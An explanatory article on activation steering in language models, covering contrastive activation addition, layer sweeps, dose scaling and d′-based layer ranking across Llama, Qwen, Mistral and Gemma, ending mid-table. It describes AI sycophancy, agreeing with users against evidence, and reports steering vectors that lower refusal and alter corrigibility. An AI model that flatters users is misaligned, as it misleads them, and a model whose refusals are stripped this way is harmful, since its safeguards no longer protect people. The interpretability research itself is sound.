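# Activation steering across model architectures: does one best layer generalise, and where do bias, factual recall and sycophancy sit in different models?

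## What does activation steering change inside a language model?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs by adding a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the model's internal state partway through its processing. The user's prompt and the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tried this on Llama 2 7B Chat, a small chat model from Meta. They wrote that people should eat only dessert at every meal and asked for the model's opinion. The reply described this as a great idea when they added a vector for sycophancy, and declined to recommend the diet when they subtracted the same vector.

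A model of this kind processes text in a few dozen successive steps, called layers, and researchers can add the vector at any of them. They have to find out by experiment which layer works best, whether the same is true in other models, and how that layer relates to the one where the behaviour arises.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). A model turns each token into a vector (4,096 numbers long in Llama 2 7B) and passes it through a stack of layers, or decoder blocks. After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses those scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text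 and runs again.

Each layer holds two modules. The attention module moves information between positions, so that the vector at the last word of "The Colosseum is in" can pick up what the model holds at "Colosseum". It can look back along the text but never ahead. The MLP module (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network of the older kind) works on each position separately. Both modules read the vector, compute something from it and add the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. If one leaves aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the update at layer ℓ is a plain sum:

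```
x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)
```

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ at one token position. The attention output a(ℓ) is computed from x(ℓ−1) at this and earlier positions, and the MLP output m(ℓ) is computed from x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ). Layers count from 0, so x(−1) is the embedding, the token's initial vector. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so its final state at any position is the sum of 65 vectors: one embedding, 32 attention outputs and 32 MLP outputs.

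Steering adds a sixty-sixth vector to the stream. Elhage and colleagues observe that information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so a vector added after layer 13 has a direct route to the output. It also changes the input to layers 14 to 31, and therefore the 36 vectors they contribute. Attention at later positions reads the altered state too. The experimenter sets only the added vector, and its formula can't be used to calculate these downstream changes in advance, which is the main reason people find good layers by trial and error.

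### How to make a steering vector

The most common method is contrastive activation addition (CAA), introduced by Panickssery and colleagues. It starts with pairs of texts that differ only in whether they show the behaviour. *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, a 2023 post that preceded the CAA paper, gives a typical sycophancy pair. A user introduces himself as a PhD candidate working on language processing and complains that private firms have too much influence on his field. He then asks whether the model (A) agrees or (B) disagrees. The two texts are identical up to the answer, where one ends with (A), the sycophantic choice, and the other with (B).

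The experimenter runs the model on both texts, records the residual stream at the answer letter, subtracts one record from the other and averages over all N pairs:

```
v(ℓ) = (1/N) · Σ ( h⁺(ℓ) − h⁻(ℓ) )
```

where h⁺ is the activation (the recorded state) for the answer that shows the behaviour and h⁻ the activation for its opposite. Whatever the two texts share cancels in the subtraction. The letters themselves do not cancel within a pair, and Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by letter. The sycophantic answer therefore has to be A in some pairs and B in others, or the vector will partly encode the alphabet. They used 1,000 pairs for sycophancy. An earlier method had worked from a single pair, which in their account made it unreliable across behaviours and prompts.

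To steer, the experimenter adds a multiple of the vector back into the stream:

```
x′(ℓ) = x(ℓ) + α · v(ℓ)
```

A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour, and a negative α pushes it away. The dessert example used α values of 2 and −2, applied at layer 13 to every position after the user's prompt.

The effect of a CAA vector depends on its direction as well as its size. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested this on four models and seven behaviours by swapping each CAA vector for random vectors of the same length. The CAA vectors shifted the probability of the targeted answer by 0.124 on average in the intended direction, and the random ones shifted it by almost nothing. Shuffling the labels within the pairs before averaging also removed the effect. Raj cautions that this does not make the direction the model's one true representation of the behaviour. Steering also affects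 more than the targeted behaviour. At settings that Raj had chosen to protect three standard benchmarks, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems still fell by about 10 percentage points on average, though most of the individual drops were within the noise.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that CAA adds the same amount however much of the behaviour is already present, so α alone does not determine how the steered model will act. Whether a vector appears to work also depends on the test, so a claim that some layer controls sycophancy needs to state which test was used. In Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13, Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy vector worked as intended on open-ended questions. GPT-4 scored the answers for sycophancy on a ten-point scale, giving 0.26 with the vector subtracted, 0.58 without steering and 1.26 with the vector added. On multiple-choice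 questions, adding and subtracting the vector both lowered the probability that the model gave the sycophantic option, from 0.69 without steering to 0.62 and 0.54 respectively.

### The layer as a free choice

The two formulas don't specify which layer ℓ to use. The residual stream has the same width at every layer, so one set of pairs yields a separate vector for each layer, and the experimenter can add any of them. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) did this for every layer of the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2. The 70B version has 80 layers, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B has 28.

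A steering vector can also work at layers other than the one it came from. Panickssery and colleagues took vectors from layer 13 and added them at other layers of the same model. The vectors still worked, at some earlier layers better than at layer 13 itself, but lost most of their effect around layer 17. Early studies also chose very different layers. The 2023 post took its sycophancy vector from layers 28 to 30 of the 32 in Llama 2 7B, very near the output, and reported a clear effect. The CAA paper later the same year chose layer 13 for the chat version of that model.

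The description "CAA at layer 13" doesn't specify which token positions receive the vector. Panickssery and colleagues added it only after the prompt, whereas the scaling study added it at every position, including the prompt. Researchers usually choose a layer through a layer sweep, steering at each layer in turn and comparing the effects. A fair comparison must also account for the relative dose, which is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the residual stream at that layer.

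Models with different numbers of layers need a common scale. Fractional depth divides the layer number by the number of the last layer:

```
fractional depth = ℓ / (L − 1)
```

with L the number of layers, so that the first layer sits at 0 and the last at 1. Raj's procedure selected layer 16 for sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and layer 18 in Qwen2.5 7B. The first is at 16/31, or 0.52, and the second at 18/27, or 0.67. Two layers' difference in the raw numbers turns out to be about 15 per cent of the model's depth. Off-by-one errors are easy to make here, since some authors count from 1; their layer 16 is layer 15 on the scale used here, at 0.48. And the scale only measures position. Two layers at 0.5 in two models may be doing quite different work.

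### Probes, the logit lens and patching

Steering is one of several ways to connect a behaviour with a layer. Three others supply much of the evidence on where behaviours sit.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a property of the text can be read from the model's activations at a given layer. It takes those activations as input and predicts the property, which the experimenter already knows. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the idea for neural networks in general and found that classes became steadily easier to separate with depth. On language models, researchers usually train one probe per layer. *LPASS* (2025) gives the example of predicting how many lines a piece of code has. A successful probe shows that the information is present, though the model may not use it.

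The logit lens estimates which answer a model would favour if it stopped at a middle layer. The method, proposed by nostalgebraist in *interpreting GPT* (2020), applies the unembedding step, which normally follows the last layer, to the state at that middle layer. In GPT-2, the early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, and later ones came gradually closer to the final prediction. But when a text about the word "plasma" called for that word again, it appeared only in the last layers, although the model must have carried it in some form throughout. The lens also fails to produce plausible predictions for two other openly available models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). A late reading can therefore mean that the answer formed late or that the lens could not decode it earlier.

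Activation patching tests whether the state at a given layer affects the model's answer by replacing that state and checking whether the answer changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in" as an example. The experimenter runs the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs the second with one activation replaced by the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information about which landmark was meant. Repeating this at each layer maps only what differs between the two prompts, so it misses any mechanism that both use in the same way.

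The direction of copying also matters. Pasting a clean activation into a run with a corrupted prompt tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer, while pasting a corrupted one into a clean run tests whether the clean activation is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If either of two components can supply the answer, restoring one is enough to recover it, but corrupting only one changes nothing. Causal tracing, which many studies of factual recall use, is a form of patching that corrupts the prompt with random noise.

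Patching replaces a state in the residual stream with one the model produced on another prompt. Steering adds an average direction at a strength the experimenter chooses, which may create a state that no prompt would produce. Showing that a behaviour can be read at a layer, that patching there changes it, and that steering there controls it best are therefore three separate findings, and each is weak evidence for the others.

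### Sycophancy, bias and factual recall

Sycophancy here means agreeing with the user's stated view against the evidence or the model's own answer. The 2023 post separates opinion sycophancy, on questions with no correct answer, from dishonest sycophancy, where the model repeats a user's factual error. The pairs used to build most CAA vectors test opinion sycophancy, with questions about politics and language research. The post argued that the two kinds share a cause, because its opinion vector also made Llama 2 7B less truthful on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The later CAA paper found a much weaker link in the chat model. Adding the vector lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 0.05, and subtracting it raised the probability by 0.01. It seems safest to treat the two kinds as related behaviours that may not share a layer.

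"Bias" covers two things, and a model could have either without the other. Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model describes or treats people according to their gender, ethnicity, religion or a similar trait. Lincroft and colleagues give a small example from a workshop with philosophy students, in which one participant gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of male and female counterparts (king and queen, actor and actress) that ended with "pilot". Under the logit lens, "steward" ranked highly at several earlier layers, but the final layer's top prediction was "co", presumably for copilot. The participant was unsure what to conclude from this, and a single prompt is not enough to support a general conclusion. Cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement caused by an irrelevant feature of the question, as when an arbitrary number in the prompt shifts an estimate towards that number.

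Sycophancy and both kinds of bias are tendencies with opposites, so an experimenter can write pairs of answers that show each tendency and its opposite. Factual recall has no such opposite because it is a process, such as getting from "The Colosseum is in" to "Rome". Subtracting the activations for the Louvre from those for the Colosseum gives a vector for the difference between two landmarks, not for recall. The nearest tendency is hallucination. CAA has a vector for it, but that vector shifts the model between accepting and rejecting made-up claims and does not show where the model retrieves true ones. Researchers therefore mostly locate recall by patching and related methods, so a statement such as "facts sit earlier than sycophancy" will often reflect the difference in methods as much as any difference between the behaviours.

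### Architecture and model family

A model's architecture is what its layers contain, how many layers it has and how wide its residual stream is. A model family is a line of models from one developer, such as Llama or Qwen, that share much of their training and design. Raj lists the architecture of the four models in the study. Attention heads are the parallel units of an attention module. When a model has fewer key-value heads than attention heads, several attention heads share part of their computation.

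| Model | Layers | Width of residual stream | Attention heads | Key-value heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 28 | 3,584 | 28 | 4 |

On these measures, Llama 3.1 is closer to Mistral, a model from a different company, than to Llama 2. All four models are transformers that stack attention and MLP modules as described above. Much of what separates them is the text their developers trained them on and the later tuning that turned them into assistants.

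Some other models have a different kind of architecture. A state-space model has no attention module and instead carries information forward in a fixed-size summary that it updates with each token. Hybrid models mix such layers with attention layers. Mixture-of-experts models keep attention but split the MLP module into many smaller networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. An experimenter can add a vector to the residual stream of these models too, but different modules read it, and Raj warns that the results may not extend to mixture-of-experts models. Llama and Qwen2.5 don't differ in these ways, so comparing them mainly compares model families. If their best layers differ, the cause could be the four-layer difference in depth, the difference in stream width or the difference in training, and we can't tell which from the finished models alone.

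## How is the best steering layer found by testing every layer?

The first sycophancy vectors came from layers that the experimenter had picked in advance. *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering* tested only layers 28, 29 and 30 of base Llama 2 7B, which has no chat training, and gave its examples at layer 29, a fractional depth of 0.94. The vector averaged 5,000 pairs. Testing three neighbouring layers can't show whether any of the model's other 29 layers would have worked better.

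A follow-up from August 2023, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, moved to the chat version. It tested steering vectors built for layers 21 to 28 with multipliers of 50 and −50, and Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the free-text answers for truthfulness. Steering worked at several of those layers. A smaller test of layers 10 to 20 found no significant effect at most of them, though layer 15 was an unexplained exception.

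In December 2023 Panickssery and colleagues published a sweep of every layer in the same chat model. They used α values of −1 and 1 and measured the probability of the answer letters on 50 questions per behaviour. The effect peaked at and around layer 13, a fractional depth of about 0.42. In the 13B chat model, which has 40 layers, it usually peaked at layer 14 or 15 (0.36 or 0.38). The 7B peak fell inside the range where the follow-up had found almost nothing. The two experiments differed in steering strength, questions and scoring, and we can't tell which of these explains the different results.

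Steering also had the weakest effect on sycophancy. At layer 13 of the 7B chat model, the gap between adding and subtracting the vector was 0.71 for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) but only 0.08 for sycophancy. The evidence for choosing layer 13 comes mainly from the other six behaviours.

### A peak-effect rule, step by step

Raj sets out a sweep in enough detail to repeat it. The experimenter first builds a vector at every layer, then measures its effect on validation questions that played no part in building it. For each question, the model gives a score z⁺ to the answer that shows the behaviour and z⁻ to its opposite. The experimenter converts these into a probability that leaves out every other token, and averages over the questions:

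```
B(α, ℓ) = mean of  exp(z⁺) / ( exp(z⁺) + exp(z⁻) )
```

A coarse scan comes next. It steers at every layer with α = −1 and α = 1 and finds the layer with the largest separation, B(+1, ℓ) − B(−1, ℓ). The experimenter then takes the nine layers centred on that one and tests each at nine coefficients: −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. At each of the nine layers, two numbers summarise the result:

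```
G⁺(ℓ) = largest value of B(α, ℓ) − B(0, ℓ) over positive α
G⁻(ℓ) = largest value of B(0, ℓ) − B(α, ℓ) over negative α
```

The rule selects the layer with the largest sum, G⁺ + G⁻. The table below gives an example with invented numbers for a 32-layer model whose unsteered score is 0.60. It shows five of the nine layers in the window, and the other four are assumed to score lower.

| Layer | B at α = −1 | B at α = 1 | Separation | G⁺ (at α) | G⁻ (at α) | Sum |
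|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.06 (2) | 0.10 (−2) | 0.16 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.13 (2) | 0.18 (−2) | 0.31 |
| 13 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.10 (1) | 0.19 (−1.5) | 0.29 |
| 14 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.18 (2) | 0.25 (−2) | 0.43 |
| 16 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.14 (2) | 0.16 (−2) | 0.30 |

The coarse scan picks layer 13, so the window runs from layer 9 to layer 17. The rule selects layer 14 because the effect there keeps growing up to α = 2 in both directions, while the positive effect at layer 13 stops growing at α = 1. Raj notes that the selected layer need not be the coarse maximum in the real data either.

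With 32 layers, the coarse scan takes 64 steered runs and the window adds 54 new ones, for a total of 118. Testing eight non-zero coefficients at every layer would take 256. However, layers outside the window are not tested again, so the two-stage search misses the full effect of any that need α = 2 to show it.

The sum of the two gains can also hide a failure in one direction. Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score whether they added or subtracted it. By Raj's definitions, testing it only at ±1 would give G⁺ = −0.07 and G⁻ = 0.15. The total, 0.08, is positive even though the vector could only reduce the behaviour at that layer, so the two gains are worth reporting separately.

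### Why one α is a different dose at each layer

The coarse scan wrongly treats α = 1 as the same intervention at every layer. The residual stream usually gets longer through the model because each layer adds to it. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured this in several models. In GPT2-XL the stream's length grew by about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41, so a vector of fixed length would be nearly five times smaller relative to the stream at layer 41 than at layer 5. Their preferred explanation is that layer normalisation makes it hard for a layer to cancel what is already in the stream, and easier to outweigh it by adding something slightly larger. The growth curves varied between models, and in some the length fell over part of the depth, so no standard correction will work for all of them.

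CAA vectors have no fixed length either, since the difference between the two kinds of answer changes from layer to layer as well. The relative dose takes both lengths into account. In Raj's notation:

```
η = |α| · m(ℓ) / r(ℓ)
```

where r(ℓ) is the average length of the unsteered stream at layer ℓ and m(ℓ) is the length of the steering vector there. (Raj rescales the vectors for all seven behaviours to their average length at each layer, so m(ℓ) is the same for every behaviour.) If the vector is 8 units long and the stream 40, then α = 1 gives a relative dose of 0.20.

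Changing α can then change which layer looks best. The numbers here are again invented:

| Layer | Vector length | Stream length | η at α = 1 | η at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 24 | 10 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Suppose that at both layers the effect grows until η reaches about 0.25, then falls as the output breaks down. At α = 1, layer 12 will show the larger effect because η is half as large at layer 24. At α = 2, layer 12 is past its useful range, so a sweep of the same model favours layer 24.

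Panickssery and colleagues list this problem among their paper's limitations. Their sweep used one constant multiplier and did not adjust for the natural growth in vector length, but different layers might need different strengths. The August follow-up had already found that normalised vectors needed larger multipliers at later layers. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a matching pattern in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Large fixed coefficients hurt accuracy on a knowledge test at early layers, and later layers generally did better, though at least part of that advantage may come from the steering strength.

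One remedy is to define the strength relative to the stream. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) multiplies a vector of length 1 by α and by the length of the current activation, so α = 0.1 always adds a vector a tenth as long as the activation. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a model that handles images as well as text, rejects this unit and measures strength in multiples of the contrast vector instead. At layers 22 to 24, its model's stream was about 244 to 391 units long, while the contrast vectors were 33 to 59. A strength of 1 on the stream's scale would have been roughly seven times larger than any contrast in the data, which the paper predicts would produce broken text. Either unit is defensible, but α = 1 in the first paper is about seven times α = 1 in the second, so a reader comparing best layers across studies has to convert.

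The same relative dose may not have the same effect at every layer, though. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) steered a 2-billion-parameter model with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many candidate features. The residual stream's length was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, close to the output, and measured steerability collapsed at the later layer. The study attributes this to its fixed grid of coefficients, which applied about 2.5 times as much force there. But its description suggests that the coefficients multiplied the stream's length. If so, the relative dose was the same at both layers, and the model tolerated it less well near the output.

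At extreme strengths the comparison between layers stops meaning much. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) writes the final state of a steered model as

```
x(final) = x(ℓ) + α · v + R(α)
```

where R(α) is everything that the later layers add. Each later module reads a normalised copy of the stream, so its output has a ceiling, and R(α) stays bounded however large α becomes. The term α·v eventually swamps the rest. The last normalisation then removes its length, and the model's token scores depend only on the direction of v, whatever the prompt was. A sweep at such strengths would compare what the vectors decode to, and would say little about how the layers process them.

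One of Raj's experiments suggests that the peak near the middle is not just a product of uneven doses. It held the relative dose, η, at 0.20 at seven depths in each of four models and measured how much a vector for one behaviour changed the other six. The average change was about 0.036 at a fractional depth of 0.42 and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths, including 0.33 and 0.50. Because the relative dose was constant, a difference that large is hard to attribute to stream length. However, the experiment measured side effects rather than effects on the targeted behaviour, and it tested only seven depths.

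### What else moves the peak

The best layer may depend on how steering is scored. Most sweeps use answer-letter probabilities because they take little compute and need no judge, but a layer that controls the choice between A and B may not control a written answer. Raj chose layers using answer letters, then tested three behaviours on free text, with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, as a blind judge scoring from 0 to 4. Steering still worked well for sycophancy, which scored 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector added. It failed for hallucination, where the score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether the vector was added or subtracted. Raj didn't repeat the layer sweep on free text, so we don't know whether another layer would have handled hallucination better.

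The choice of layer can also depend on whether the sweep counts one steering direction or both. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* found that the effect on refusal peaked about 40% of the way through the layers. The positive and negative peaks were two layers apart in the 7B model, one apart in the 13B and at the same layer in the 70B, gaps small enough to be noise. More clearly, steering away from refusal had the larger effect in all three models. The study suggests that chat training had already pushed refusal close to its maximum. Panickssery and colleagues' figures for the 7B model fit that account: steering raised the refusal score from 0.74 to only 0.89, but lowered it to 0.42. A direction with so much more room will dominate a sum like Raj's, so someone who only wants to reduce sycophancy would do better to rank layers by G⁻ alone.

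The effective strength also depends on which token positions receive the vector. Adding it at every token, as the scaling study did, gives the attention modules in later layers many altered positions to read from. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) added it only at the opening bracket just before the answer letter in its multiple-choice tests. For free text, the paper compared vectors built from activations averaged over the whole response, at its last token, and at the last token before the response begins. The best layer found with one of these vectors may not be the best for another.

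A sweep can only find the best layer and steering strength among those it tests. Hundia and colleagues tested layers 10 to 31 in all three models because earlier work had found little effect outside the middle layers. Gemma 2 9B, one of the three, has 42 layers, so its last ten went untested. Similarly, if the coefficient grid stops at 2, as in Raj's rule, and 2 works best at some layer, a larger coefficient might have worked even better there.

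Several layers often steer nearly as well as the best one. In Llama 2 7B Chat, Raj's rule selected layer 12 for sycophancy where Panickssery and colleagues had used layer 13, and the one-layer gap tells us very little. Hundia and colleagues compared a full sweep of 22 layers with a test of only three per behaviour, shortlisted by a predictor that needs little compute. At the median, the best of the three came within 0.02 of the full sweep's accuracy, or one question in their 50-question test set. A range of layers that perform about equally well would often describe such results better than a single layer number.

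### Selection noise

Even if a sweep had none of these problems, taking the highest of many noisy scores would exaggerate the result. Suppose that all 32 layers of a model work equally well, with a true score of 0.80, and that the experimenter tests each layer on a different set of 50 questions, each marked right or wrong. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 0.06. The highest of 32 independent scores will on average be about two standard errors too high, so one layer will appear to be the best, with a score of around 0.92, even though all the layers are equally good. Real sweeps reuse the same questions at every layer, and neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so the errors are correlated and the exaggeration is smaller, though still present.

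In the sycophancy results of Hundia and colleagues, the evidence for a best layer in Llama 3.1 8B is a gain of one test question. The unsteered model scored 0.86, and the best setting out of 22 layers and five strengths scored 0.88. The layer that their predictor ranked first scored 0.82, two questions below the unsteered model. In Gemma 2 9B the best setting raised sycophancy from 0.54 to 0.78, or 12 questions, an effect large enough to make a layer search useful. Llama already gave the sycophantic answer so often that adding the vector had little room to increase it. Subtracting the vector at each layer instead might have shown clearer differences between layers.

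### Safeguards for a sweep

The simplest way to avoid inflating the measured effect is to choose the layer on one set of questions and report its effect on another. Panickssery and colleagues used the same 50 questions for both. This hardly matters for corrigibility, where the gap is 0.71, but it might for sycophancy. Raj split the sycophancy data into 900 pairs for building the vector, 300 questions for selection and 300 for the final test, and allowed no change of layer or strength after seeing the test results. Across 109 settings, the average gain was 0.125 on the selection data and 0.124 on the test data, so choosing the maximum had inflated the figures very little.

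That agreement shows that the chosen layers work on new questions, but not that they are the best layers, because the test covered only the layers already selected. To check where the peak is, an experimenter could redraw the selection questions at random many times, repeat the selection each time and count how often each layer comes first. Raj used 10,000 such redraws to put error bars on the response curves, not on the choice of layer.

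Comparing a steering vector with random directions helps show whether its effect depends on its direction or would follow from any disturbance. A reader of the original 2023 post pointed out that TruthfulQA questions often have two obvious answers, the popular one and the true one, so almost any disturbance might switch the model from one to the other. The reader suggested trying vectors for unrelated contrasts, such as love and hate. Raj's controls address this concern. The strictest one scales a random vector until it disturbs the model's predictions on 48 unrelated prompts about as much as the CAA vector does. On average, these random vectors barely changed the targeted behaviour.

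The comparison with shuffled labels was less decisive, because those vectors varied more. The CAA vector exceeded the top of their range at only 79 of the 109 settings. Raj treats this result as descriptive because each range came from only 20 vectors. A shuffled vector can by chance point partly along the true direction or partly against it, which may explain the variation. Raj ran all these controls only at the selected layers. To compare layers, it would make sense to run them at every layer, since a random vector may have a larger effect at some layers than at others.

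The last safeguard is a limit on how much steering may damage the model. The two-answer score doesn't measure such damage, because it compares only the probabilities of A and B. If steering leaves the model with a 2 per cent chance of answering A, a 1 per cent chance of answering B and a 97 per cent chance of producing something useless, the score for A is still 0.67. Panickssery and colleagues checked for damage with ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a knowledge test. At layer 14 of the 13B model, subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 0.63 to 0.58, and adding it left that probability almost unchanged.

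Raj's procedure allowed a maximum loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three benchmarks, measured at the pessimistic end of the confidence interval. At the 1-point limit, the best permitted strength was zero, meaning no steering, in 32 of 56 cases. Of the other 24, only 9 kept their effect and stayed within the limit on new data. At the 3-point limit, 40 of 55 did.

However, the limit applied only to the choice of strength, after the rule had fixed the layer. A neighbouring layer with a slightly smaller effect and much less damage would have been rejected before anyone measured the damage. For practical use it would be better to compare layers by the largest effect each can produce within the limit, but this means running the benchmarks at every candidate layer, which takes considerably more compute.

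## Can the layer be chosen without a full sweep, and is it the same for every input?

A full sweep takes a lot of compute. Hundia and colleagues needed 110 steered runs for each behaviour in each model to test 22 layers at five steering strengths, and a judge also had to score any free-text answers. Many researchers skip the sweep and use a default, such as layer 18 in Llama models. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) argues that models differ in depth, so even a loose default like "the middle layers" doesn't transfer between them.

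An experimenter can avoid a full sweep by ranking the layers with a score computed from the activations used to build the steering vector. The experimenter has already recorded these activations, so the ranking needs no steered runs, and only the top few layers need testing.

### Ranking layers by d′

The discriminability index, d′, measures how well the two kinds of answer separate along the steering vector. The experimenter finds each activation's position on the line through the two class averages, then divides the distance between the averages by the typical spread within a class:

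```
d′ = | mean(P⁺) − mean(P⁻) | / √( ½ · ( var(P⁺) + var(P⁻) ) )
```

P⁺ holds the positions for answers that show the behaviour, and P⁻ holds those for their opposites. Suppose the averages of the two sets are 8 units apart at one layer, and the positions in each set have a standard deviation of 2.6. Then d′ is 8/2.6, or about 3.1. At a later layer the averages are 16 units apart but the standard deviation is 7.8, so d′ is about 2.1. The later layer ranks lower, even though its steering vector is twice as long, because its sets overlap more. If the positions in each set follow a bell curve, about 15 per cent of activations at the later layer fall on the wrong side of the midpoint, compared with 6 per cent at the earlier layer.

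Doubling every activation would leave d′ unchanged, so the growth of the residual stream doesn't distort this ranking as it does a sweep at constant α.

Joschka Braun and colleagues had used d′ to predict which behaviours respond to steering at one fixed layer of Llama 2 7B Chat. Hundia and colleagues used it to compare layers within a model. They tested sycophancy, survival instinct, myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward now), hallucination and corrigibility on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. For each behaviour they built vectors from 300 pairs, chose settings on 50 further questions and tested them on another 50. Their measure of success was the share of the best layer's gain that the d′ layers recovered:

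```
share recovered = (score at chosen layer − unsteered score) / (score at best layer − unsteered score)
```

On multiple-choice questions, the layer with the highest d′ recovered a median of 83 per cent, using 5 steered runs instead of 110. Testing the three highest-ranked layers and keeping the best one recovered 97 per cent with 15 runs. Each layer still needs five runs because d′ doesn't indicate how strongly to steer. An earlier version of the work, *Predictable Steering* by Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, used only Gemma and claimed that d′ identifies the optimal layer. The three-model version claims only that d′ finds layers that work well.

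### Where d′ fails

Some results fall well below the medians. In Llama 3.1, steering at the layer with the highest d′ raised the hallucination score from 0.36 to 0.48, while the best layer reached 0.80, so d′ recovered only 27 per cent of the available gain. Testing three layers brought the score to 0.66. Hallucination was one of the behaviours with a high d′, peaking somewhere between 5 and 10, where the two classes are almost perfectly separated, so low separation can't explain the shortfall.

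Sycophancy had a much lower d′, with a maximum between 1.7 and 2.5. On the bell-curve assumption, 11 to 20 per cent of the activations were on the wrong side of the midpoint even at the best-separated layer. In Llama 3.1, testing the top three layers did no better than testing only the top one, which scored 0.82, below the unsteered 0.86. Because the best layer gained only 0.02, the formula gives a recovery of −200 per cent. That figure rests on two or three test questions and exaggerates the failure. A score computed without steering can't be used to detect that a model has so little room to change.

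With free text, the results depended on which tokens the vector came from. Hundia and colleagues had each model answer the same questions twice, once with an instruction to show the behaviour and once with the opposite instruction. They built vectors from 128 such pairs and tested them on 32 questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They discarded any setting at which more than three of the 32 answers stopped being fluent. Scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and the figure in brackets is the best layer in the full sweep.

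| Vector built from | Median recovered, top 1 / top 3 | Sycophancy, Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy, Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the response | 89% / 100% | 0.39 → 0.88 / 0.89 (0.89) | 0.41 → 0.83 / 0.83 (0.89) |
| Last token before the response | 80% / 99% | 0.43 → 0.76 / 0.86 (0.87) | 0.41 → 0.78 / 0.86 (0.92) |
| Last token of the response | 33% / 90% | 0.40 → 0.69 / 0.69 (0.69) | 0.39 → 0.46 / 0.52 (0.84) |

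The failure on Llama disappears here, probably because its unsteered free-text answers left plenty of room for more sycophancy. Qwen has a different problem in the bottom row, where one of its layers steers well with the last-token vector, reaching 0.84, but isn't among the three with the highest d′. On this evidence, averaging over the whole response is the safest choice, though 32 questions are too few to settle small differences.

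### Choosing several layers together

Steering at several layers may give more control than steering at one, but it makes the search much larger. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs of layers, 4,960 sets of three and 201,376 sets of five, and each can be tested at different strengths. A vector added at layer 10 also changes the state that reaches layer 15, so a vector built for layer 15 in the unsteered model may no longer suit it. Adding three vectors at α = 1 also gives a larger total push than adding one, so it is hard to tell whether any improvement comes from the choice of layers or the extra strength.

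Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, avoid the search by scoring each layer separately and steering at the highest-scoring ones. Their score reuses the activations behind the steering vectors. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, write it as the sum of two terms:

```
S(ℓ) = D(ℓ) + C(ℓ)
D(ℓ) = B / (B + W)
```

D is discriminability, B is the variance between the class averages along the steering direction, and W is the variance within the classes. With two classes of equal size, D = d′² / (d′² + 4), so the two layers in the earlier example would score about 0.70 and 0.51. If D and d′ come from the same activations and direction, they rank the layers identically.

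C, or consistency, measures how closely the individual pairs agree with the average direction. Each pair has a difference between its two activations, and C is the mean cosine of the angle between these differences and the steering vector. If two pairs have differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1), the steering vector is their average, (2, 0), and C is 0.89. If the differences are (2, 2) and (2, −2), the average is the same but C falls to 0.71.

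Sun and colleagues report better control than existing selection strategies give. Nguyen and colleagues tested the score on five models with six sets of yes/no questions about personality traits and similar tendencies. They built the vectors from about 700 pairs and tested them on 100 further questions, with α = 1. The table gives the average percentage probability of the answer that shows the trait when steering at one, two and three layers.

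| Model | Unsteered | Random layers | Discriminability only | LayerNavigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
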